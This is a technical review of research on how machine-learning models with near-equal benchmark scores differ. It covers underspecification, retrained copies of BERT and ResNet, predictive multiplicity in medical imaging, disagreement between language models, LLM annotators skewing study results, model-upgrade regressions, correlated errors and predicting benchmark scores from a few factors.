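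D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also changed the seed in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from general text. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. MNLI scores again stayed within about a point of one another, and their rank correlation with HANS scores was 0.07. The correlation was about 0.4 for tests with spelling mistakes, so the MNLI score was some guide there. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related to one another, so a developer who picks the copy that does best on HANS can't expect it to also do best on spelling mistakes.

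D'Amour and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes in versions of BERT trained with different random seeds. The models had learned to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them did this about equally well. The researchers compared each model's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings for the same pairs with "a man" in place of "a woman". They then measured how closely the gap between the ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

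Accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly a model followed the stereotype. A developer could therefore look for a less stereotyped copy without expecting to lose much accuracy. The pretraining seed also seemed to matter, especially for pronouns, but the size of its effect is uncertain because there were only five pretraining runs.

### What retraining can miss

A new random seed is a small change, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative one that does not explore the whole set of models with the same score.

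Teney and colleagues go further with their search for equally good models that rely on different cues. For each training example they calculate the gradient of a model's output, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would alter the output most. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, they penalise similar responses by this amount:

penalty = cos²(angle between g₁ and g₂)

The penalty is 1 when both models respond to the same change and 0 when their gradients are at right angles. The more models a developer can train this way without losing ordinary accuracy, the less the data determine how a model behaves. Teney and colleagues report that some of these models do better on shifted data than models trained in the ordinary way, and that they can combine useful cues from several models into one model. But deciding which cues are useful still requires either examples from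 the new setting or knowledge of the task.

### Accuracy on the line

Among models with different scores, however, accuracy on ordinary test data often closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, R² was 0.997 when the shifted data came from a later attempt to recreate the same test. In a separate comparison using satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984, with the shifted score measured as accuracy in the worst-performing region.

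The models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it. For shifts like these, a developer who improves the ordinary score can expect the shifted score to improve too.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Imagine two classes of input as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α, multiplies their width by γ, and moves them some distance in a random direction. If Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

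Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

With α/γ equal to 0.7, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy (one standard deviation) would get about 76% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% (two standard deviations) would get about 92%. The random movement adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on, so the movement hardly affects any classifier.

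The theory assumes that the shift does not depend on the models. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their random-feature networks. It can also disappear when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs, but only 0.44 when it was equally strong in every direction.

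Their most serious exception is detecting cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so the random seed was not the only cause. One possible reason is that slides from the same hospital look alike. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues filled the test set with near-copies of a few images and found that scores on shifted data varied more. A model that misclassifies one image will probably misclassify its near-copies too, so a single difference between models changes the score a lot. The sentences in HANS follow a few patterns, which may partly explain why its scores vary so widely.

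*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training data, combined with many input features irrelevant to the task, can make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Under those conditions, the model with the higher ordinary score tends to do worse after the shift.

### How a strong trend and a wide spread can coexist

On most shifts there is no contradiction between the line and the retraining experiments, because R² depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose that the shifted score rises by b points for each point of ordinary accuracy, and that it also varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of s. If V is the variance of ordinary accuracy among the models, then

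R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

If b = 1 and s = 2.4 points, the spread of ResNet-50 on pixelated images, then R² is 225/(225 + 5.76), or about 0.98, in a collection of good and bad models whose ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among 50 copies whose ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, R² is about 0.002. The variation unrelated to ordinary accuracy is the same size in both groups, but it accounts for little of the variance in pixelated-image accuracy in the first group and almost all of it in the second.

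The results for ResNet-50 and BiT show the same thing with real models. BiT's ordinary accuracy was about 10 points higher than ResNet-50's, and its accuracy on pixelated images was 36 points higher, a gap far larger than the spread between copies of either model. The ordinary score was a good reason to choose BiT over ResNet-50, but it was no help in choosing between copies of ResNet-50.

A low correlation among retrained copies is therefore not alarming in itself, because copies with almost equal scores will nearly always show one. The size of the spread in their scores on the new inputs matters more. On the recreated CIFAR-10 test, where R² is 0.997, the spread among models with equal original scores must be small. On the tissue slides and the swapped sentences, it was large enough to separate a useful model from a useless one.

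Teney and colleagues argue that developers can't use ordinary accuracy to choose a model for shifted data without further assumptions. The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data is best understood as one such assumption. It has held for many shifts, but a developer has to test models on some data from the new setting to know whether it holds there.

### Conflicting predictions for the same person

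Even if accuracy on ordinary data perfectly predicted accuracy on shifted data, the relationship would describe only average accuracy. Two models can have equal scores on both kinds of data and still give different answers about the same patient. Researchers call such conflicts between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often near-identical models disagree on medical images. They trained 1,500 models on blood cell images, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with 50 copies for each combination of dataset and model design. Only the starting weights of the final layer differed between copies. They called an image unstable if the 50 copies did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one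 design trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasounds.

The 50% figure would probably be lower with fewer copies, because an image counts as unstable if even one copy out of 50 gives a different answer from the rest. The breast ultrasound dataset was also very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues considered two models equally good if the uncertainty ranges around their accuracies overlapped, and by that standard all but two of the models in their main experiments were indistinguishable from the best of their group. With only 156 test images, the ranges can overlap even when the accuracies are 16 percentage points apart. They also ran a more sensitive test that compares two models image by image. For one design on CT scans, only 12% of the copies were indistinguishable from the best copy on the test images, although the best of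 50 copies ranks first partly by luck.

They next asked whether larger models conflict less, comparing a network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million:

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
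| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasounds | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

The larger network substantially reduced conflict on the two data sets where it was also clearly more accurate, but made almost no difference on the others. Black and colleagues had argued earlier that extra capacity should increase conflict, because a more flexible model can draw more varied boundaries between classes. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that once a network has more parameters than training examples, as both of theirs did, capacity affects conflict mainly through its effect on accuracy. On chest X-rays, the share of stable images hardly changed, even though about 5% of the images switched between stable and unstable.

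By a known result, two retrained networks from a well-calibrated group should disagree about as often as one of them errs, so more accurate networks should disagree less. The 100 BERT models disagreed on only 6.9% of MNLI items, though their error rate was about 16%. They made many of the same mistakes, and comparing copies cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make.

### Reducing the conflict

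The simplest remedy is to run several models, accept a prediction only when they all agree, and send the other cases to a human expert. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten models. Separate groups usually agreed with each other more often than single models did, and the predictions they made were more often correct, but they gave no answer for some patients. The method did not help consistently on breast ultrasounds, and on chest X-rays it accepted many wrong predictions because the models made the same errors.

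Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, applied a similar idea to language models, including large ones that they fine-tuned to classify table rows. Their rule for sending a case to an expert considers how decisively a group of models favours one answer and how much each model's prediction changes when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. They report that groups let far fewer wrong predictions through unchecked than a single model did, while sending moderately more cases to experts. Fairly small groups came close to the results of a much larger one. They also warn that two small groups from the same training procedure can still reach different decisions about a borderline case.

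Another approach is to edit the predictions until the models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) does this with the 25 best models for each of four prediction tasks, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or will reoffend within two years. The procedure finds the two models that disagree most and the cases where one gives consistently higher probabilities than the other. It uses held-out data to find which model is less accurate on those cases, then moves that model's predictions towards both the true outcomes and the average of all 25 models. It keeps the change only if the model's error falls, then repeats this with other pairs.

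Haghighat and colleagues counted two models as disagreeing when their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The procedure cut such disagreements by 91% to 99.8%. Compared with simply averaging the models, it lowered accuracy by 0.7% on the reoffending task and raised it by up to 2.6% on the other three. But it reduced the error between the final predictions and the outcomes of similar people in the held-out data by only 1% to 5%. A separate correction for each model's local bias reduced that error by 6% to 14%, but lowered overall accuracy somewhat when used alone.

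## Do language models with similar scores give the same answers?

Retrained copies of a model share a design and most of their training. Customers usually choose between language models from different companies, which have less in common, so their answers might differ more even when their scores are similar. In *Benchmark Illusion* (February 2026), Eddie Yang and Dashun Wang compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. They counted a disagreement whenever two models chose different options. Models that scored above 60% disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions.

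Yang and Wang take these figures as evidence of systematic differences between the models, but they are also evidence of shared errors. If two models had 70% accuracy and independent errors, exactly one would be right on 42% of questions. Both would be wrong on another 9%, sometimes with different answers, so they would disagree on between 42% and 51% of questions. Every disagreement rate for the stronger models is lower. But the comparison depends on the models' accuracy, since two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on only 32% to 36%.

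A disagreement also doesn't always mean that one of the models was right. For two models with 70% accuracy, let c be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. Both are then wrong on 0.3 − c/2 of the questions, so

c ≤ disagreement rate ≤ 0.3 + c/2

If two models disagree on 38% of questions, one must therefore be right and the other wrong on at least 16% of all questions. But two models that disagree on 16% could have got the same questions right and differed only in which wrong options they chose.

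Some of the disagreements between models may come from near-ties between options. The models all answered fixed prompts with deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable answer. A second run should therefore give the same answers, and Yang and Wang infer that the disagreements are not random noise. However, if one model gives option B a probability of 40% and option C 39%, and another has them the other way round, deterministic decoding turns two nearly identical distributions into a disagreement. A slight rewording of the question might remove it. We can't tell from the chosen options how many of the disagreements are near-ties.

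The evidence is also dated. The GPQA answers came from HELM, and the MMLU-Pro answers came from that benchmark's creators, who published it in 2024, so the top models in the MMLU-Pro comparison are probably about two years old. More accurate models can disagree on fewer questions, because two models that are both right give the same answer.

### When a model's answers become data

Disagreement on individual items matters little to someone who only needs a certain number of right answers. It matters much more to researchers who use a language model to label thousands of texts and then look for patterns in the labels. Yang and Wang illustrate the danger with a simulated study of whether a new antibiotic causes more allergic reactions. An annotator reads the notes of 10,000 patients and records who had a reaction. The true chance of one follows the equation

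log-odds of a reaction = −1 + drug + stay

"Drug" is 1 for patients on the new antibiotic and 0 for the others, and "stay" is the length of the hospital stay on a standard scale. The true effect of the drug is therefore 1.0. About 50% of patients on the drug have a reaction, compared with about 30% of the others.

The first annotator gets 15% of all labels wrong at random. The second misses 25% of the reactions among patients on the drug but only 1% of those among the others. The third misses 3% of the reactions among patients on the drug and 30% of those among the others. The recorded shares in this table follow from those error rates, and Yang and Wang report the estimated effects.

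| Annotator | Accuracy | Reactions recorded, on the drug | Reactions recorded, others | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses reactions to the drug | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses reactions in the others | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produces the estimate closest to the truth. Random errors shrink the estimated gap between the two groups of patients, but errors concentrated in one group can shrink it further or widen it. The two more accurate annotators differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, yet one's estimate is nearly four times the other's. This bias is avoided only if an annotator's errors average out to zero for every kind of patient in the analysis, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

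Yang and Wang chose these error rates to make their point, so the simulation shows what can happen rather than how often it does. They also reanalysed two published studies. One was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Human graders had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the programme raised the scores on social studies essays by 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade the same essays with the same rubric. The benefit was significant with every model's scores, but its size ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

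Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human graders' scores, 0.73, but produced only a modest effect. Gemma's scores had a lower correlation, 0.65, but produced the estimate closest to the original. A correlation, like an accuracy score, can be high even if a model is slightly too harsh on one group of pupils.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news more often than it connects them with bad news. The original researchers used labels from crowdworkers and found that it did, by about 24 percentage points. Two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, reproduced a significant effect in that direction. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result, with officials connected more often to bad news. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments.

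Whether a news report implicitly credits an official is a matter of judgement, and the crowdworkers' labels may also be wrong. The reanalyses also don't compare models with equal benchmark scores. Yang and Wang describe all eight models as high-performing, but the eight include models with 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, so differences in ability may explain part of the spread. Still, a researcher who used only one of these models would have had no sign that another would reverse the finding. Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong models and having people label a selected portion of the texts to correct the models' systematic errors.

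### What changes when a company upgrades its model

AI companies retire old models on a schedule, so businesses that built software on them have to switch to a successor, usually after looking at its total scores. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how such a switch affects results on individual items. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They kept every setting the same except the model's name.

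The study put each item to each model 50 times, for 135,000 responses in all, and estimated the model's pass probability on that item from the share of correct responses. An item counted as reliably improved or regressed if its pass probability changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many items at once.

Some items could meet both conditions by luck, so Xu and Wu calculated how many would do so if the two models were really the same. For each item they pooled the 100 results from the two models, dealt them at random into two groups of 50 and ran the whole classification again. This is a permutation null, and they repeated it 1,000 times for each pair of models and each benchmark. In at least 95% of the shuffles, not a single item counted as changed. With the real labels, between 12% and 24% did:

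| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items improved | Items regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
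| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, some items got better and others got worse. The largest gain, 7.3 points on hard mathematics, came with reliable regressions on six of the 100 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored just two points lower than GPT-5.4 on IFBench, but results changed reliably, for better or worse, on almost a quarter of the prompts. A business that adopted every upgrade with a higher total score would have accepted regressions on 4.4% to 8.3% of items.

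The result on IFBench also depended on the grader. IFBench has a strict grader and a loose one, which checks the same instructions but ignores certain differences in surface formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading but only 0.04 points below under loose grading, so nearly all of the loss came from formatting. These formatting differences may not matter to a person reading the reply, but they can cause a program that expects an exact format to fail.

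These percentages probably overstate how much a typical workload would change. Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks with many items that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, because an item that every model always passes or always fails can't reveal a change. They left out MMLU-Pro because only 2 of the 30 items sampled were like this. They also tested the three models one after another. If OpenAI altered its service between the phases, the effect would look like a difference between models, and the permutation null would not detect it.

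### Why one answer per question misleads

Most evaluators ask each question once and count flips, which are questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if both models have the same probability p of answering a question correctly, a flip occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half the time at p = 0.5. Real changes can also go unnoticed. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.8 with one model to 0.4 with the other, a single pair of answers shows a loss 48% of the time, no difference 44% of the time and an apparent gain 8% of the time.

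Xu and Wu checked how much this matters by drawing one of the 50 responses at random for each model and item. The nine comparisons in their table included 457 reliable changes. The single answers flipped in the same direction as the reliable change in 207 cases, flipped in the opposite direction in 18 and showed no difference in 232. Of the 396 flips in total, 171 were on items with no reliable change, though some of those items may have changed by too little for 50 responses to establish.

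A list of flips from a single run is a poor guide to which items a new model handles worse, because some flips happen by chance. Chance flips tend to occur about equally in both directions, so the list gives a better idea of the balance between gains and losses. Comparisons between companies' models have the same problem. When an evaluator asks each question once, some of the disagreements between models would also appear between two runs of one model with random sampling.

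### Similar totals, different subjects

Asking every question 50 times is expensive, but an evaluator can also learn a good deal by dividing the questions into groups. The SuperGPQA score rose by 3.8 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose by 8.4 points on the 156 questions that the benchmark labels easy and by 0.1 points on the 140 it labels hard.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions from BenchHub, a collection that labels the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject, by the skill they require and by whether they concern a particular culture. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five points, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. When the difference was instead measured in each subject, regardless of which model was ahead, and then averaged across subjects, the median was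 4.70 points and the largest was 8.46.

Some increase is inevitable, because one model's lead in science and the other's lead in art cancel out in the total but not in an average that ignores which model is ahead. Smaller groups of questions also give noisier results, but noise can't explain all of the increase. The median difference was just as large, 5.02 points, when the questions were divided by skill into only three groups, which averaged about 11,000 questions each.

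These differences can affect which model a customer should buy. Among all pairs of the 15 models, 29.5% changed order between science and the combined art and sports category. Qwen3-30B scored highest on a BenchHub test for a legal chatbot, which used legal questions that require reasoning and free-form answers, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B scored highest on a general test balanced across subjects.

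Whether a total represents a model's performance across subjects also depends on the benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, developed a measure of this called Harmony and applied it to 19 benchmarks with 36 models. They group questions that produce similar output distributions in a model, then calculate the model's accuracy aᵢ in each of the k groups. Each group gets a weight

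pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − ā)/b)²)

where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions, ā is the overall accuracy and b is set from the typical spread between groups. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they calculate

Harmony = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

The result is 1 if all groups have the same size and the same accuracy. It falls if one group dominates the benchmark or if accuracy on some groups is far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed some questions from the over-represented groups. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, but scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, often shifted significantly, so a model's score there can depend on the mix of questions.

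### More capable models share more mistakes

Several large comparisons suggest that models are becoming more alike as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measure. It adapts Geirhos and colleagues' κ, which treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure counts agreement only when the answers match, and it uses the models' probabilities as well as their top choices. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would pick the same option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.

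For the chance level, they imagine two unrelated models with the same average probabilities of a correct answer, P₁ and P₂, that spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With m options per question,

chance agreement = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)/(m − 1)

Putting these two quantities into the formula for κ gives CAPA ("chance adjusted probabilistic agreement"). We can apply it to Yang and Wang's disagreement rates by giving each chosen answer a probability of 1. If two models each have 70% accuracy on questions with ten options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50. A pair that disagrees on 38% of questions then has a CAPA of 0.24, and a pair that disagrees on 16% has a CAPA of 0.68. Both pairs agree more often than unrelated models would.

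Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that versions of the same model would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

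A rise in CAPA could partly reflect models becoming more confident. For example, two identical models that put 70% on the right option for every question and divide the rest evenly have a CAPA of 0, because answers drawn from such uncertain distributions match no more often than chance. But Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

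*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that when two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Errors in the answer key may contribute to this last result. If the key is wrong and two accurate models both choose the true answer, the evaluator will record a shared mistake.

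Models can also share a mistake because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this. They ran 38 models five times on every question from ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all combinations of runs in which at least one was wrong. They compared this with a baseline built from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answer to each question.

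On average, pairs of models still shared more errors than the baseline predicted, but the excess was smaller when the two models wrote differently. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity in writing by compressing the models' answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The baseline uses each model's average error rate, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

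Taking a vote among several models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, which would have lowered its accuracy even without shared errors. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so different models got different questions right, but a simple vote could not identify which model was right.

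Similarity also affects evaluations in which one language model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 models without an answer key. After allowing for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

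### Questions with no right answer

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models questions with many valid answers, so that being correct would not make the models agree. One example was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and each received 96 such prompts, in most cases eight times each.

The models often gave the same answer. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word accounted for at least 80% of all answers. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than the people's.

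Oak was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the instruction about length, so the one-word limit did not create the pattern. Word frequency does not explain it either, since the models' favourite was the most common word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. In three open model families whose developers had released intermediate versions, the largest single shift towards the popular answers came during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example replies.

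The models still differed in how conventional their answers were. Parikh scored each model by its average surprisal, the −log₂ of the probability of its answers among those of all the other models. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most conventional answers, at 1.00 bits, and Phi-4, a small open model, had the least conventional, at 5.30. Models from the same company and generation could differ too. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit all eight times and averaged 1.76 bits, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.19. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when they became less conventional.

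## How well do a few scores predict a model's other scores?

Two models with the same score can give different answers, but scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. A model that does well on science questions usually does well on mathematics and programming too. If a few scores can predict dozens of others, trained models differ in only a few ways, at least in the abilities that benchmarks measure. Scores would then constrain a model much more tightly than the theory of equal-score sets requires.

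Researchers study this with a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Many cells are empty, because nobody runs every test on every model. Here is a small invented example:

| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 55 | ? | ? |

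C and D have the same science score, but D is 10 points better at maths and 10 points worse at coding and long documents. B and E also share a science score, and B is 10 points better at maths. If the pattern holds, E should score 65 for coding and 60 for long documents, 10 points higher than B on each.

The whole table comes from two numbers for each model, a general ability a and a lean towards maths t:

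science = 40 + 10a

maths = 20 + 20a + 5t

coding = 30 + 15a − 5t

long documents = 35 + 10a − 5t

E's science score implies that a is 2, and its maths score then implies that t is −1. Numbers like a and t are called latent factors because we infer them from the pattern of scores and can't measure them directly. Low-rank completion fills the empty cells on the assumption that a few such factors generate the table. With real data, a computer has to estimate the factors and the coefficients together from the known cells, and the scores fit the pattern only approximately.

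### Recovering hidden scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models from 13 companies on 133 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, web search, images, long documents and much else. They found scores for only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible pairs of model and benchmark (23.3%).

They found that two factors describe this matrix well. When they hid known scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of factors, two gave the lowest error. Two was still the best number on their main scale when they removed the newest 17 models from the training data and predicted each one separately, so the result did not depend on copying scores from a model's close relatives. In four blocks of the matrix with no missing cells, two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation among models, but these blocks are small. In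 the one with 13 benchmarks and only six models, two factors explained 96% of the variation, but the top two would have explained at least 40% whatever the scores were, because five factors can always describe the differences among six models.

The first factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second factor separates long-document and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics tests.

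Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress on this structure. It first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing value as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + two-factor correction

Then it converts the result back to a percentage. The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. The comparison with other methods shows where the accuracy comes from:

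| Method | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | about 10 |
| The same, adjusted for the model's overall strength | about 8 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, shown scores of five similar models without names | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, shown the same scores with names | 3.5 |

Knowing a model's overall strength removes only about a fifth of the error, and the finer pattern of its scores removes much more. GPT-5.5 did best when it was given the names, but it may have reproduced published results from its training data. In two independent collections, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points. Guessing each benchmark's median gave a median error of 7.0 points in one collection and 4.1 in the other, HELM, so the benefit of using the factors varies between collections.

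When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the same category as the target, such as all the other mathematics tests, the prediction error did not change significantly. BenchPress can apparently predict a mathematics score about as well from tests of other subjects alone, which particularly supports the idea that some of a model's scores tightly constrain the rest.

### Five scores and a new model

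A developer who can afford only a few tests would like to know which ones best predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the other scores in the matrix and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Predictions from those five scores had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 when the choice was restricted to cheap benchmarks.

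Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the set as a permanent list. They also counted the scores they already knew as predictions with zero error. These make up as many as five of a model's scores, and a model in the matrix has 31 on average.

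The test of BenchPress on newly released models is closer to real use. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, BenchPress was trained only on models released earlier. It was then given a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Revealed scores count as zero error here as well, which lowers the median error a lot when ten are revealed. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the matrix. If ten of the 21 errors are zero, the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors, so its reported error of 0.5 points is the error of the best prediction, not a typical one. The distortion is smaller for models with many scores. For the three with more than 60, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median error was 4.7 to 7.0 points with five scores revealed and 4.2 to 5.7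 with ten.

Predictions are worse for benchmarks with widely varying scores, few known scores, or no other benchmark that tracks them closely. They are also worse for weaker models and for models with no close match in the matrix. BenchPress can estimate which of its predictions are risky, and the median error was only 1.8 points on the 20% it rated least risky. But some errors are very large, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed intervals about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time.

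### How many factors are there?

The idea comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that g describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A model could acquire many skills without having anything like g.

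The number of factors a study finds in language models' scores depends on which models and tests it includes. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's review, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, using 29 models and 27 tasks. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

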